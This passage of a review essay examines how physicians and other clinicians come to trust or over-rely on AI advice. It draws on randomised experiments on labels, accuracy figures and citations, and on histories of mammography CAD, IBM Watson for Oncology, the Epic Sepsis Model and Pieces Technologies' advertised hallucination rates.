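Choudhury and colleagues told participants directly when the AI was wrong. On a ward, the only sign of a problem may be a pattern across many patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians notice such a pattern. In two experiments with 223 physicians in total, each physician treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

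In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated from 0 to 100 how well the drug worked for each group.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: the drug works equally well in both groups** | | |
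| Patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Expected recoveries, treated or not | 65% | 48% |
| Rated effectiveness (correct answer: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| **Experiment 2: the drug does nothing** | | |
| Patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Expected recoveries, treated or not | 70% | 70% |
| Rated effectiveness (correct answer: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The recoveries expected from the treatment rates show how the physicians' own choices could have misled them in the first experiment. More of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered because more of them received the drug. A physician who noticed only how many patients recovered in each group would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the mistake, she had to compare recovery among treated patients across the two groups.

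The second experiment removed this source of confusion, since both groups recovered equally often. The physicians still thought that the drug worked, and that it worked better in patients the AI had labelled as sensitive. Treating more patients against the AI's advice did not correct them. Physicians who gave the drug to more of the "less sensitive" patients tended to think it was more effective for those patients (a correlation of 0.57). Many of those patients recovered after receiving the drug, and the physicians apparently credited the drug.

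Trust in AI does not seem to explain these mistakes. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their view of this system's reliability predicted how differently they treated the two groups. But they gave those ratings after treating the patients, so the ratings may not reflect what they thought while deciding. Lay people had made the same mistakes in an earlier version by Vinas and colleagues that did not present the labels as an AI's work. The labels alone may have shaped what people expected to see.

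The physicians started with no record of the system's past performance, and nobody told them whether anyone had tested it. Vinas and colleagues think that most probably assumed someone had. They also accept that following the label may have been reasonable when neither the disease nor the drug was familiar. This is a good defence of how the physicians treated the first few patients, but a weaker defence of the ratings they gave after 60 patients. A real physician would know more about her patients, although she would rarely see 60 similar ones in a row and learn each result immediately.

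Clinicians can use a faulty system for a long time without learning that it is faulty. In the second experiment, a table of recovery rates by label and treatment would have shown both mistakes. A hospital can produce such a table from its records more easily than a clinician can from memory.

### Familiarity with AI in general

Researchers know less about how familiarity affects trust than about how a system's record does. About half of Choudhury's participants (32 of 68) had used AI in medical practice during the previous six months, but the main analysis included their wish to use AI, not their prior use. Each extra point on a five-point scale of that wish was associated with 0.39 points more trust in the recommendations. Participants' general trust in AI at the start had no clear relationship with their later ratings. A nurse may want to use AI because she has used it often or because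 she never has, so the wish to use it is a poor measure of familiarity.

Interviews suggest that a new system can make some clinicians cautious. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, physicians discussed an AI decision support system they had just tried in an experiment. One said the system immediately pointed their thinking in a direction, but they did not follow it completely, partly because they were using it for the first time. If this caution comes from novelty, it could fade with use even if the physician never learns how often the system is right.

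Knowing a lot about AI does not necessarily protect clinicians from flawed advice. The physicians in the Lahore trial had been trained in AI and still did worse when its advice was flawed. However, their training covered AI in general and did not include a record of how this model performed on cases like theirs.

The radiologist Paola Clauser warns, in an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), that even experienced readers who are accustomed to a good AI system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. This is plausible, but the experiments with clinicians have been too short to test it. In another editorial, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess call for studies of how radiologists' use of AI changes as they gain experience with it.

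### An experiment that would isolate the record

Researchers could test whether a good record makes clinicians less critical by randomly dividing them into four groups, each of which first works through the same 50 practice cases:

- **Strong record:** The AI is right in all 50 cases, and the clinicians learn the correct answer after each one.
- **Weak record:** The AI is right in 40 of the 50, and the clinicians again learn the correct answers.
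- **Exposure only:** The AI is right in all 50, but the clinicians never learn the correct answers.
- **No experience:** The clinicians diagnose the 50 cases without AI and learn the correct answers.

All four groups would then diagnose 40 new cases with the same AI advice, which would be wrong in ten. The clinicians would give a diagnosis before and after seeing the advice, and would not learn the correct answers until the end. Before starting, each clinician would estimate how many of the AI's next 100 recommendations would be right.

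Comparing the strong and weak records would show the effect of past success. Comparing exposure alone with no experience would show the effect of familiarity when clinicians get no results, although those who saw the AI would still notice how often it agreed with them. If a strong record lowered RSR and raised RAIR but left *d′* unchanged, that would mean it had made clinicians more willing to accept advice, whether right or wrong. A fall in *d′* would suggest that they had also become worse at spotting errors, perhaps because they had stopped checking. Researchers could test that explanation by logging whether clinicians opened the scan or the laboratory results.

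Five of the ten wrong recommendations should concern kinds of patient that appeared in the practice cases, and the other five kinds that did not. A clinician with specific trust would be more careful with the unfamiliar patients. If she relied on the AI equally for both, she would be applying its record to patients the record doesn't cover.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose clinicians abandon a correct first answer after wrong advice 30% of the time when the system's record is weak and 40% of the time when it is strong. Suppose also that each clinician is initially right in six of the ten cases with wrong advice, and that decisions by the same clinician are weakly correlated (0.1). The researchers would then need about 90 clinicians in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of about 360 is more than 13 times the number Dratsch and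 colleagues recruited.

Even then, clinicians would notice some of the AI's errors during the test, which would gradually weaken its strong record. The first wrong recommendation each clinician sees gives the cleanest comparison, but a study using only that one would need nearly 600 clinicians in each group. Few laboratories could recruit that many, though a large hospital system could add the cases to its staff's existing online training.

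## Experiments on what clinicians are told or shown about a system

With some tools, a clinician may never have much evidence beyond what others have told her. Pálfi and colleagues point out that a GP sees too few patients with possible cancer, and learns what happened to too few of them, to judge a cancer risk calculator from experience. Several researchers have randomly varied the description or label clinicians were given, which is far easier than varying their experience over months of use. The effects on reliance were mostly small or inconsistent, and few of the experiments included wrong advice.

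### Telling GPs how accurate an algorithm is

The experiment in which 157 GPs moved their risk estimates just over halfway towards an algorithm's advice also tested a cue that might affect trust. The algorithm was QCancer, a validated calculator built into the software of some British practices. Each GP read 20 short cases of patients with symptoms that could mean bowel cancer, in two sessions of ten, and estimated the risk before and after seeing QCancer's figure.

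Before the first case, 80 of the GPs read a description of the algorithm. According to the description, the algorithm came from a study of 2.5 million UK patients and, in a separate group of patients, correctly distinguished those with cancer from those without it about 90% of the time. They could view the description during three practice cases, and they saw it again before the second session. The other 77 GPs read nothing about how the algorithm worked or how well it performed.

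The GPs' first estimates differed from the algorithm's by an average of 16.5 percentage points, and their revised estimates were an average of 10.2 points closer to the algorithm's. In the preregistered analysis, which adjusted for the initial gap, the description added 0.37 points to this movement (95% confidence interval −1.17 to 1.90). Pálfi and colleagues conclude that the information had no effect.

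The conclusion that the description had no effect is slightly stronger than the data can support. It rests on a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the results. The results were about three times as likely if the description did nothing as if it worked, which only just passes the usual threshold. It passes only if we assume that an effective description could plausibly add several points. If the researchers had expected a smaller effect, the same data would have been inconclusive. A simpler, unplanned analysis that ignored the starting distance estimated an effect of 1.42 points and gave weak evidence that the description worked (p = 0.07). The planned analysis is the better guide, because a GP who starts further from the algorithm has further to move. Its upper limit of 1.9 points, over an average distance of 16.5, would raise the weight of advice by roughly 0.12,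 so a large effect is unlikely but a modest one remains possible.

The GPs may have trusted the algorithm already. Most had a favourable view of cancer risk algorithms at the start, and the invitation had told them that the study was about algorithms. Those who read no description could still assume that university researchers would not give them an inaccurate one. The experiment may therefore have compared GPs who were told the algorithm performed well with GPs who already assumed it did. A third group, told that the algorithm discriminated correctly only 60% of the time, would have shown whether GPs respond to such figures.

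The figure was also of limited help with the task. It means that, given one patient with cancer and one without, the algorithm assigns the higher risk to the patient with cancer about 90% of the time. Halving all of the algorithm's risk estimates would not change this figure. A GP choosing between her own estimate of 10% and the algorithm's 30% therefore knew that the algorithm ranks patients well, but not whether 30% was about right.

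None of the advice contained planted errors, so the experiment cannot show whether the description would have led GPs to accept wrong advice. Pálfi and colleagues think the GPs would have done best by adopting nearly all of QCancer's estimates. In this setting, a description that made GPs rely more on QCancer would have helped.

### Longer descriptions and performance figures

Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, tested a similar description on 420 American physicians in family and internal medicine. The physicians imagined a patient with symptoms of depression or attention deficit disorder, and a fictional tool called MedAssist that advised for or against treatment. Some read five sentences about the tool and others ten. The extra sentences covered where it was developed, its training data, and its AUC, a discrimination figure like the one Pálfi's GPs received.

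The longer description had no reliable effect. Physicians who read it rated their confidence in their own decision 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for testing several outcomes. The description made no detectable difference to whether physicians thought MedAssist had improved their care, would choose to use it, or would treat the patient. The comparison was planned, since the study's protocol, *Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care*, had listed the amount of information among the factors to vary. But only about 4% of invited physicians took part, and they answered between May 2023 and January 2024, when far fewer physicians had used AI at work than now.

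Kim and colleagues also asked physicians how familiar they were with AI. Those who had used it in practice or research, or who said they knew it well, agreed 0.35 points more strongly that MedAssist had improved their care. They did not report more trust in the tool or more willingness to use it. Experience with AI was not randomly assigned, so physicians who had sought it out may already have been more inclined to see a benefit.

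Performance figures raised clinicians' trust in one experiment, according to the review by Jackson and colleagues. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation*, asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on 25 scans with help from a model that was 88.0% accurate. The surgeons averaged 82.5% alone and 87.7% with the model's predictions, about the same as the model. We can't tell from the rise in trust whether the performance figures made the surgeons more likely to follow the model when it was wrong.

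The neurosurgeons' result is compatible with Pálfi's because the neurosurgeons reported more trust, whereas the GPs did not detectably change their reliance. Pálfi could not compare trust between the two groups of GPs, since only those who had read the description rated their trust. A performance figure could well raise trust scores without changing decisions, just as the AI label in Gaube's experiment lowered ratings of the advice without detectably changing its influence.

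Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, randomly varied both the accuracy that lay participants were told a model had and the accuracy they then observed. They measured trust by questionnaire and by how often people changed their predictions to match the model's. Both kinds of accuracy affected trust, and the effect of the stated figure depended on the observed one. A claim about accuracy may therefore influence users differently on the first day than after a month of use. However, the participants, unlike clinicians, had no professional knowledge to compare with the model's predictions and no responsibility for a patient.

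Clinicians also seem to respond less to general facts about a model than to information about the current patient. Jackson and colleagues describe two studies that compared explanations of a particular recommendation with explanations of the model's design and overall performance. Explaining the particular recommendation led to more accurate decisions in one study and more agreement with the AI in the other. An accuracy figure that a clinician read during training may have little influence by the hundredth alert, so publishing such figures may do little to correct misplaced trust. A cue that appears beside every recommendation could have more effect.

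### Citations that seem to support the answer

Language-model assistants increasingly cite their sources, and a citation is a cue to trust the answer. Chanda and colleagues built CORA, an assistant that answers questions about skin disease after searching guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and links to what it finds. In their study, 46 physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and gave a final answer. The researchers instructed them to judge the support regardless of whether they thought the answer was right.

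| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician first right, CORA wrong: kept own answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who saw support in the citations were much more willing to accept CORA's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Response bias, calculated with signal-detection formulas, was −0.56 (leaning towards acceptance) when a citation seemed supportive and 0.91 (leaning strongly towards rejection) when none did. The physicians were also worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones when a citation seemed supportive (a *d′* of 0.34 against 0.99), but there were so few wrong answers that this difference could easily be due to chance.

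These physicians had just looked at the sources and judged each one, a step a busy doctor would often skip. In 15 of 23 cases, they still switched from a right answer to a wrong one that seemed to be supported by a source.

Even so, it was sensible to take the citations seriously. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians who rated the citations saw support for its answer, and on 65.8% when they did not. In 144 disagreements, a citation seemed supportive and either the physician or CORA was right. CORA was right in 121 of these, and the physicians' final answers were right in 101. Accepting CORA's answer every time would have given the physicians 20 more right answers overall, even after losing the eight diagnoses they had correctly defended. With a tool that more often attached plausible sources to wrong answers, always accepting its answer could leave physicians with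 fewer right answers.

The fall in resistance from 92% to 34.8% is based on 48 decisions. The confidence intervals are wide (79% to 100% and 17% to 53%) but do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The cause of the fall is much less certain, because physicians judged for themselves whether the sources supported the answer, and support was not randomly assigned. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have read an ambiguous passage as favouring CORA. A wrong answer that a textbook passage appears to support may also be more plausible, and so would have persuaded her without any citation. Every answer came with sources, so the study also cannot isolate the effect of merely having a citation. Showing the same wrong answer to some physicians with a supportive-looking source, and to others with an irrelevant source or none, would separate these possibilities.

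Some studies have also tested the certainty a system displays and the tone of its advice. Jackson and colleagues describe a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians diagnosed more accurately when the computer displayed how certain it was, but did worse when it displayed high certainty. In another study, people agreed with advice more often when the system phrased it as an instruction than when it described the situation. Both cues come from the system itself rather than from outside evidence, and a vendor can change the tone without improving the model.

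### Advice labelled as an algorithm's or a colleague's

The simplest cue is whether the advice is said to come from an algorithm or a clinician. Bruun, White and colleagues (2022) varied this in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, which included 283 palliative-care clinicians, nearly all of them in the UK. Each clinician read summaries of five patients with advanced cancer and estimated each patient's chance of surviving two weeks, before and after seeing a second estimate. Every second estimate came from an algorithm called PiPS-B14. The researchers told half of the clinicians this and told the other half that it came from another clinician (a nurse if the participant was a doctor, and a doctor otherwise).

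The mean weight of advice was 0.44 when the advice was attributed to the algorithm and 0.31 when the same advice was attributed to the colleague. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.18). Professional rank does not seem to explain the gap, which was 0.13 among both doctors and nurses. If doctors had been discounting nurses' advice, the gap should have shrunk or reversed among nurses who thought a doctor was advising them.

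Bruun and colleagues also told the algorithm group that an earlier study had found PiPS-B14 as accurate as a doctor's or nurse's prediction, because few clinicians were likely to know the tool. They told the other group nothing about how good their colleague was. The extra weight could therefore come from the word "algorithm", the assurance about accuracy, or both. The label is the likelier cause, because Pálfi's GPs hardly responded to a more impressive claim. But Pálfi's experiment could not rule out an effect of about 0.12, so the cause remains uncertain.

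Labelling the advice as an algorithm's may have improved how clinicians used it. When an adviser is as accurate as the clinician, averaging their estimates works best. Both groups gave the advice less weight than that, but the algorithm group came closer. Still, clinicians had no good reason to prefer the algorithm to an equally accurate colleague. Bruun and colleagues urge caution because prognostic algorithms have not consistently beaten clinicians' own predictions of survival. They did not deliberately include wrong advice, so they measured reliance but not over-reliance.

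Other experiments with professionals point the opposite way. Jackson and colleagues cite two in which clinicians with a poor opinion of AI accepted advice more often when they thought a person had given it. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* reports that psychiatrists who rated decision support for depression care preferred the human-derived kind. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), experts rated a language model's answers to medical questions more highly when they did not know their source.

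Differences in the task may explain some of the disagreement. Clinicians often overestimate how long dying patients will live, so those who know this have a reason to welcome a calculated probability. A psychiatrist choosing a treatment may feel that a machine lacks what the choice requires. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same clinicians both kinds of task. There is no basis yet for assuming that calling advice "AI" makes clinicians in general more credulous or more sceptical.

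### Approvals and endorsements among patients

The clearest experimental evidence about regulatory approval comes from patients. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025) showed prototype information labels to 18 heart patients. The patients thought cues such as regulatory status were important, but the study did not involve randomization.

In a later randomised test, *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, several of the same researchers (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) asked 340 American patients to imagine that their doctor had recommended a smartwatch app that uses AI to detect atrial fibrillation. The patients chose one label for the app from each of 16 pairs. The labels differed in eight respects, including whether they mentioned regulatory approval, whether medical experts endorsed the app, and how well it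 performed.

Four kinds of information made patients more likely to trust and accept the app: regulatory approval, high performance, oversight by the patient's own clinician, and a statement of what the AI added to usual care. Each raised the likelihood of trust by 14.1% to 19.3% and of acceptance by 13.3% to 17.9%. Regulatory approval thus influenced patients about as much as a direct measure of accuracy. Expert endorsement is not among the four that Zhu and colleagues highlight, so the experiment does not clearly support the idea that praise from doctors makes patients more likely to trust or accept an app.

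Asking patients to choose between two labels probably exaggerates these effects, because when only one label mentions an approval, patients may infer that the other app failed to get one. In a second experiment, the same patients therefore rated four labels one at a time, which is closer to how patients encounter real devices. The same kinds of information again increased trust and the intention to use the app, with odds ratios of 1.47 to 1.73.

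These results do not transfer easily to clinicians. A patient decides once whether to wear the watch, but a clinician decides on many recommendations and can compare each with what she knows of the patient. She may also know more about what an approval involves, which could make her more or less impressed by it. No patient in the experiment received any advice from the app.

Shekar and colleagues included wrong advice in a study of 300 members of the public. Participants rated a language model's inaccurate medical answers roughly as trustworthy as doctors' answers, and said they would tend to follow the inaccurate answers. Attributing the model's answers to a doctor also increased participants' trust, but the researchers report this effect for accurate answers, where added trust does no harm.

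### No test of brand, advertising or approval among clinicians

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied a system's brand, advertising or regulatory status among clinicians and then measured how often they accepted wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, and the factors they describe include none of these three. Their review stops in May 2025 and leaves out studies with fewer than 30 clinicians, so a smaller or more recent experiment may exist. If none does, the central gap in the evidence is the lack of a direct test of whether promotion makes clinicians follow bad advice. This gap matters because brands, approvals and advertised accuracy are what vendors can offer a hospital that has not yet used their products.

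The available results can be combined to fill the gap, but only by making assumptions. Suppose an approval raised clinicians' trust by half a point on a five-point scale. Among Küper's dermatologists, each extra point of trust went with an RSR about 7 percentage points lower. If trust caused that difference, the approval would lead clinicians to abandon three or four more of every 100 right answers when the AI was wrong, and to adopt two or three more of every 100 corrections.

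The half point is a guess, because the effect of approval on trust is known only for patients. The link between trust and reliance is a correlation, so raising trust may not increase reliance. Approval might also increase reliance without raising trust. A doctor who doubts an approved tool may still follow it because she expects the decision to be easier to defend if the patient is harmed.

Researchers could run the experiment with written cases and an invented tool. They would have to mislead clinicians for an hour or so, but an ethics committee at University College London allowed Bruun and colleagues to pass off an algorithm's estimates as a colleague's. The advice would have to include both right and wrong recommendations, because a cue that raised acceptance of both might do more good than harm. Some clinicians should read that a regulator has cleared the tool, and others that the regulator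 has not yet reviewed it. A comparison group that reads nothing would not be enough, because those clinicians may assume that the tool is good, as Pálfi's GPs may have done.

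## Products promoted ahead of their evidence

No experiment appears to have varied how companies promote a product to clinicians, so the histories of heavily promoted products are the nearest substitute. They show who bought a product and why, and sometimes what clinicians did with its advice. They are weaker evidence about causes, because companies rarely depend on promotion alone. The product may also come with software the hospital already uses, or an insurer may pay extra for it.

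### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software, a forerunner of today's AI mammography tools, marks suspicious areas for the radiologist to review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such product in 1998 after promising tests on selected mammograms. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study from 2000 in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers and CAD could have reduced those misses by 77%. In another study, by Freer and Ulissey, the number of cancers found rose by 19.5%. But radiologists in that study read each mammogram first without the marks and then with them. This design can show what a second look adds, but it is poorly suited to showing whether radiologists search less carefully when they expect the software to help.

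FDA approval did little for sales at first. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 CAD was used for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* links the extra payment to a shortage of radiologists willing to read mammograms at the existing rates. The move from film to digital images also made CAD easier to install. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* reports that more than 92% of US facilities with digital mammography had CAD by 2016.

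AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* describes the first large test of CAD in ordinary practice, a 2007 study led by Joshua Fenton. Of the 43 facilities studied, seven introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, while the number of cancers found hardly changed (4.15 per 1,000 before and 4.20 after).

Other researchers disagreed. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports that Gromet's group found CAD helped a single reader catch more cancers, with only slightly more women called back for more tests. A British trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), randomly assigned 31,057 women, but it compared one reader using CAD with two readers, so it could not show what CAD adds to one reader's work. Radiologists at Fenton's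 seven facilities had used CAD for only 18 months on average and might have needed longer to learn when to dismiss its marks.

Lehman and colleagues tested that last possibility with 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. CAD did not improve accuracy, even when they left out each radiologist's first year of using it. The table gives sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) and specificity (the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared).

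| | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD | Specificity without CAD | Specificity with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton's team: seven facilities, before and after CAD | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Lehman and colleagues: all 271 radiologists | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Lehman and colleagues: 107 radiologists who read both ways | 89.6% | 83.3% | 89.6% | 90.7% |

Radiologists in Freer and Ulissey's study rejected 97.4% of CAD's marks, and *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* attributes the disappointing results to frequent false marks. But CAD could still influence radiologists who rejected most of its marks. Lehman and colleagues estimate that CAD puts 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on the mammograms of 1,000 women. At the lower figure, a radiologist who rejected 97.4% of them would still accept about 52. She would have investigated some of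 those areas without CAD, but even a fraction of 52 could account for much of the increase in callbacks at Fenton's seven facilities, where radiologists called back 31 more women per 1,000 mammograms after CAD was introduced.

CAD may also have done harm by leaving abnormalities unmarked. The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD caught fewer cancers with it, and Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment by Taplin in which radiologists were less likely to report certain visible abnormalities if CAD had not marked them. They urge caution about their own result because it comes from a subgroup and radiologists may have used CAD for the harder mammograms. If CAD did cause the whole difference, a radiologist using it would miss about one more cancer in every 3,100 mammograms. She could use CAD for years without noticing the extra missed cancers, although she would see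 its false marks every day.

The radiologist Robyn Birdwell, one of CAD's defenders, argued in 2009 that most of the evidence supported it. Fenton drew the opposite conclusion in a 2015 commentary, which The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* summarises. Lehman and colleagues calculated that CAD was by then costing the United States more than $400 million a year.

### IBM Watson for Oncology

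IBM's Watson computer became famous in 2011 by winning the television quiz *Jeopardy!* IBM later sold a version called Watson for Oncology that recommended cancer treatments. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the health news site STAT, reports that IBM promoted the product as able to draw new insights from masses of data. But its recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, who had trained it to choose the treatments they would choose. Watson searched the medical literature only for articles to show alongside the recommendation.

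Some customers misunderstood how Watson produced its advice. The chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group believed its database held the treatments that had worked best around the world. Staff at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told patients that Watson amounted to a worldwide consultation. In Lee and See's terms, these were errors about process, and a more accurate description from IBM could have corrected them. The head of IBM's health division told STAT that the sheer amount of data removed any bias from the training. IBM later said she had been talking about Watson in general.

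Three years after sales began, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use the product, at $200 to $1,000 per patient. Some signed up because they had few cancer specialists. Others wanted to save time, or expected AI to become universal and saw no reason to wait. According to The Daily Beast, a doctor at Jupiter told IBM executives that the product was worthless and that the hospital had "bought it for marketing", hoping that IBM would eventually deliver what it had promised.

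When STAT investigated, no independent study had tested whether Watson improved care. Andrew Norden, a former deputy health chief at IBM, thought Watson didn't need a trial before it was sold, and pointed out that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes. Most studies measured how often Watson agreed with a hospital's own doctors. The rate was about 33% in an unpublished Danish study and as high as 96% for some cancers elsewhere. These rates don't measure whether patients would have done better on Watson's advice. The Danish hospital dropped the project because its oncologists thought Watson gave American research too much weight.

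More serious evidence came from internal IBM slides, which Norden presented in June and July 2017 and STAT obtained in 2018. Healthcare Dive reports that they described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". According to the slides, the problem was that Watson had been trained on a few invented cases instead of real patients (Becker's Hospital Review: *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*). IBM told Fortune (2018) that this account was neither accurate nor timely. It added that Watson now covered 13 cancers and that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products, but the number of customers doesn't show whether the recommendations were safe.

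Doctors treated Watson's advice very differently from one hospital to another. At Jupiter, Watson recommended a chemotherapy regimen that the oncologists had already chosen, and one of them said the articles it supplied made him more confident in the choice. Taewoo Kang, a breast surgeon in South Korea, noticed that it sometimes recommended drugs called taxanes for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. The supporting study it displayed was of patients whose cancer had spread there, a mismatch that only someone who knew the field would have seen.

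At another Korean hospital, doctors discussed treatment with the patient while Watson's recommendations and survival figures appeared on a screen. The programme's director said it would be humiliating for a senior doctor to keep arguing for a different treatment. A doctor might therefore follow Watson's advice without trusting it.

Acceptance was highest at UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which had no cancer specialists. Its doctors followed Watson's advice nearly 100% of the time, according to Nan Chen, a manager whose company owned most of the hospital. Generalists with little cancer training often could not have judged better themselves, so this may not have been over-reliance. Following Memorial Sloan Kettering's preferences may have been their best option, even if some of the drugs were unsuitable or hard to afford. STAT's account includes no results for these patients.

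Nobody has documented harm to a patient whose doctor accepted Watson's bad advice. Fortune reports that no patients were harmed, while Healthcare Dive reports only that none died. Neither describes a review of patients' records, so both reports are weak evidence that the advice did no harm.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters and released it in 2018, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. An information sheet for customers listed its accuracy as 76% or more, Healthcare Innovation reports. This figure is an AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients. Pálfi's GPs received the same measure for QCancer. Hundreds of hospitals installed Epic's model. They had a strong medical reason to want such a tool, because guidelines recommend screening hospital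 patients for sepsis, and this one was available in a record system they already used.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 63%. Guessing would score 50%, and the model's advantage over guessing was only half of what was advertised. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, cite earlier research on admitted patients in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases at standard thresholds, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At Michigan's sepsis rate of 7%, a model with those results would flag about one patient in five.

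The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a Michigan researcher who said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a score that rises afterwards can look accurate in a test without giving them new information.

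Epic replied that customers could find accuracy measurements and information about the model's training on its UserWeb site, according to Fierce Healthcare. This information would be more useful to a hospital's data analysts than to a nurse responding to an alert. *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021), an editorial published with the Michigan study, stressed the importance of external validation.

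The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, did perform about as well as the company reported. Epic's own tests gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and in 2026 Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. All four systems had first adjusted the new model to their own data, so a hospital that skips this step may get worse results. The figures also exclude patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

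Even an accurate claim can mislead clinicians about what they will see in practice. Staff at the four systems would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues got an AUC of 0.86 when they judged the model once per patient, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction. A vendor could truthfully advertise 0.86 to nurses whose experience of the model is closer to 0.62. The improvement has also not reached everyone. By Epic's own count, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

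The 13% acknowledgement rate at one large health system suggests that many clinicians did not follow the alerts. The experiences of the nurses Beebe and Hart show pressure to comply with an alert rather than belief in it. Wong and colleagues did not design their 2026 study to measure patient outcomes, so it cannot show how many patients received treatment they did not need.

### Pieces Technologies

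Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that uses a language model to summarise hospital patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 and a "critical" rate of less than 0.001%, which is the same figure. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product, and that the company had announced more than 5.4 million summaries. The company's backers included health systems. Public accounts of the case do not show how much the advertised rate influenced the hospitals' decisions to buy.

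No independent test of the company's claimed rate of severe errors, below 1 per 100,000, appears to have been published. If the rate refers to summaries, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 of them and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the claim was true. Even at the claimed rate, 5.4 million summaries would contain up to 54 severe errors. The rate also depends on what the company counts as severe.

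In September 2024 Pieces settled with the Texas attorney general, who had alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived customers. Pieces must define the metrics in its advertising, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Legal Newsline reports that the company must also tell hospital staff how far they should rely on its products.

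The settlement did not establish the true error rate. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) notes that Pieces denied breaking the law. The company told HIPAA Journal that it believed its stated hallucination rate was accurate, and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement.

No public evidence shows that clinicians accepted false statements from these summaries or that patients suffered as a result. But a clinician who believed the advertised rate would have had little reason to look for severe errors. At an error rate of 1 per 100,000, the two-minute check of the original record in the earlier example would be worthwhile only if a missed error did at least as much harm as losing 400,000 minutes, or about nine months. If the true rate were 1 per 1,000, that threshold would fall to 4,000 minutes, or less than three days.

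### OpenEvidence and its rivals

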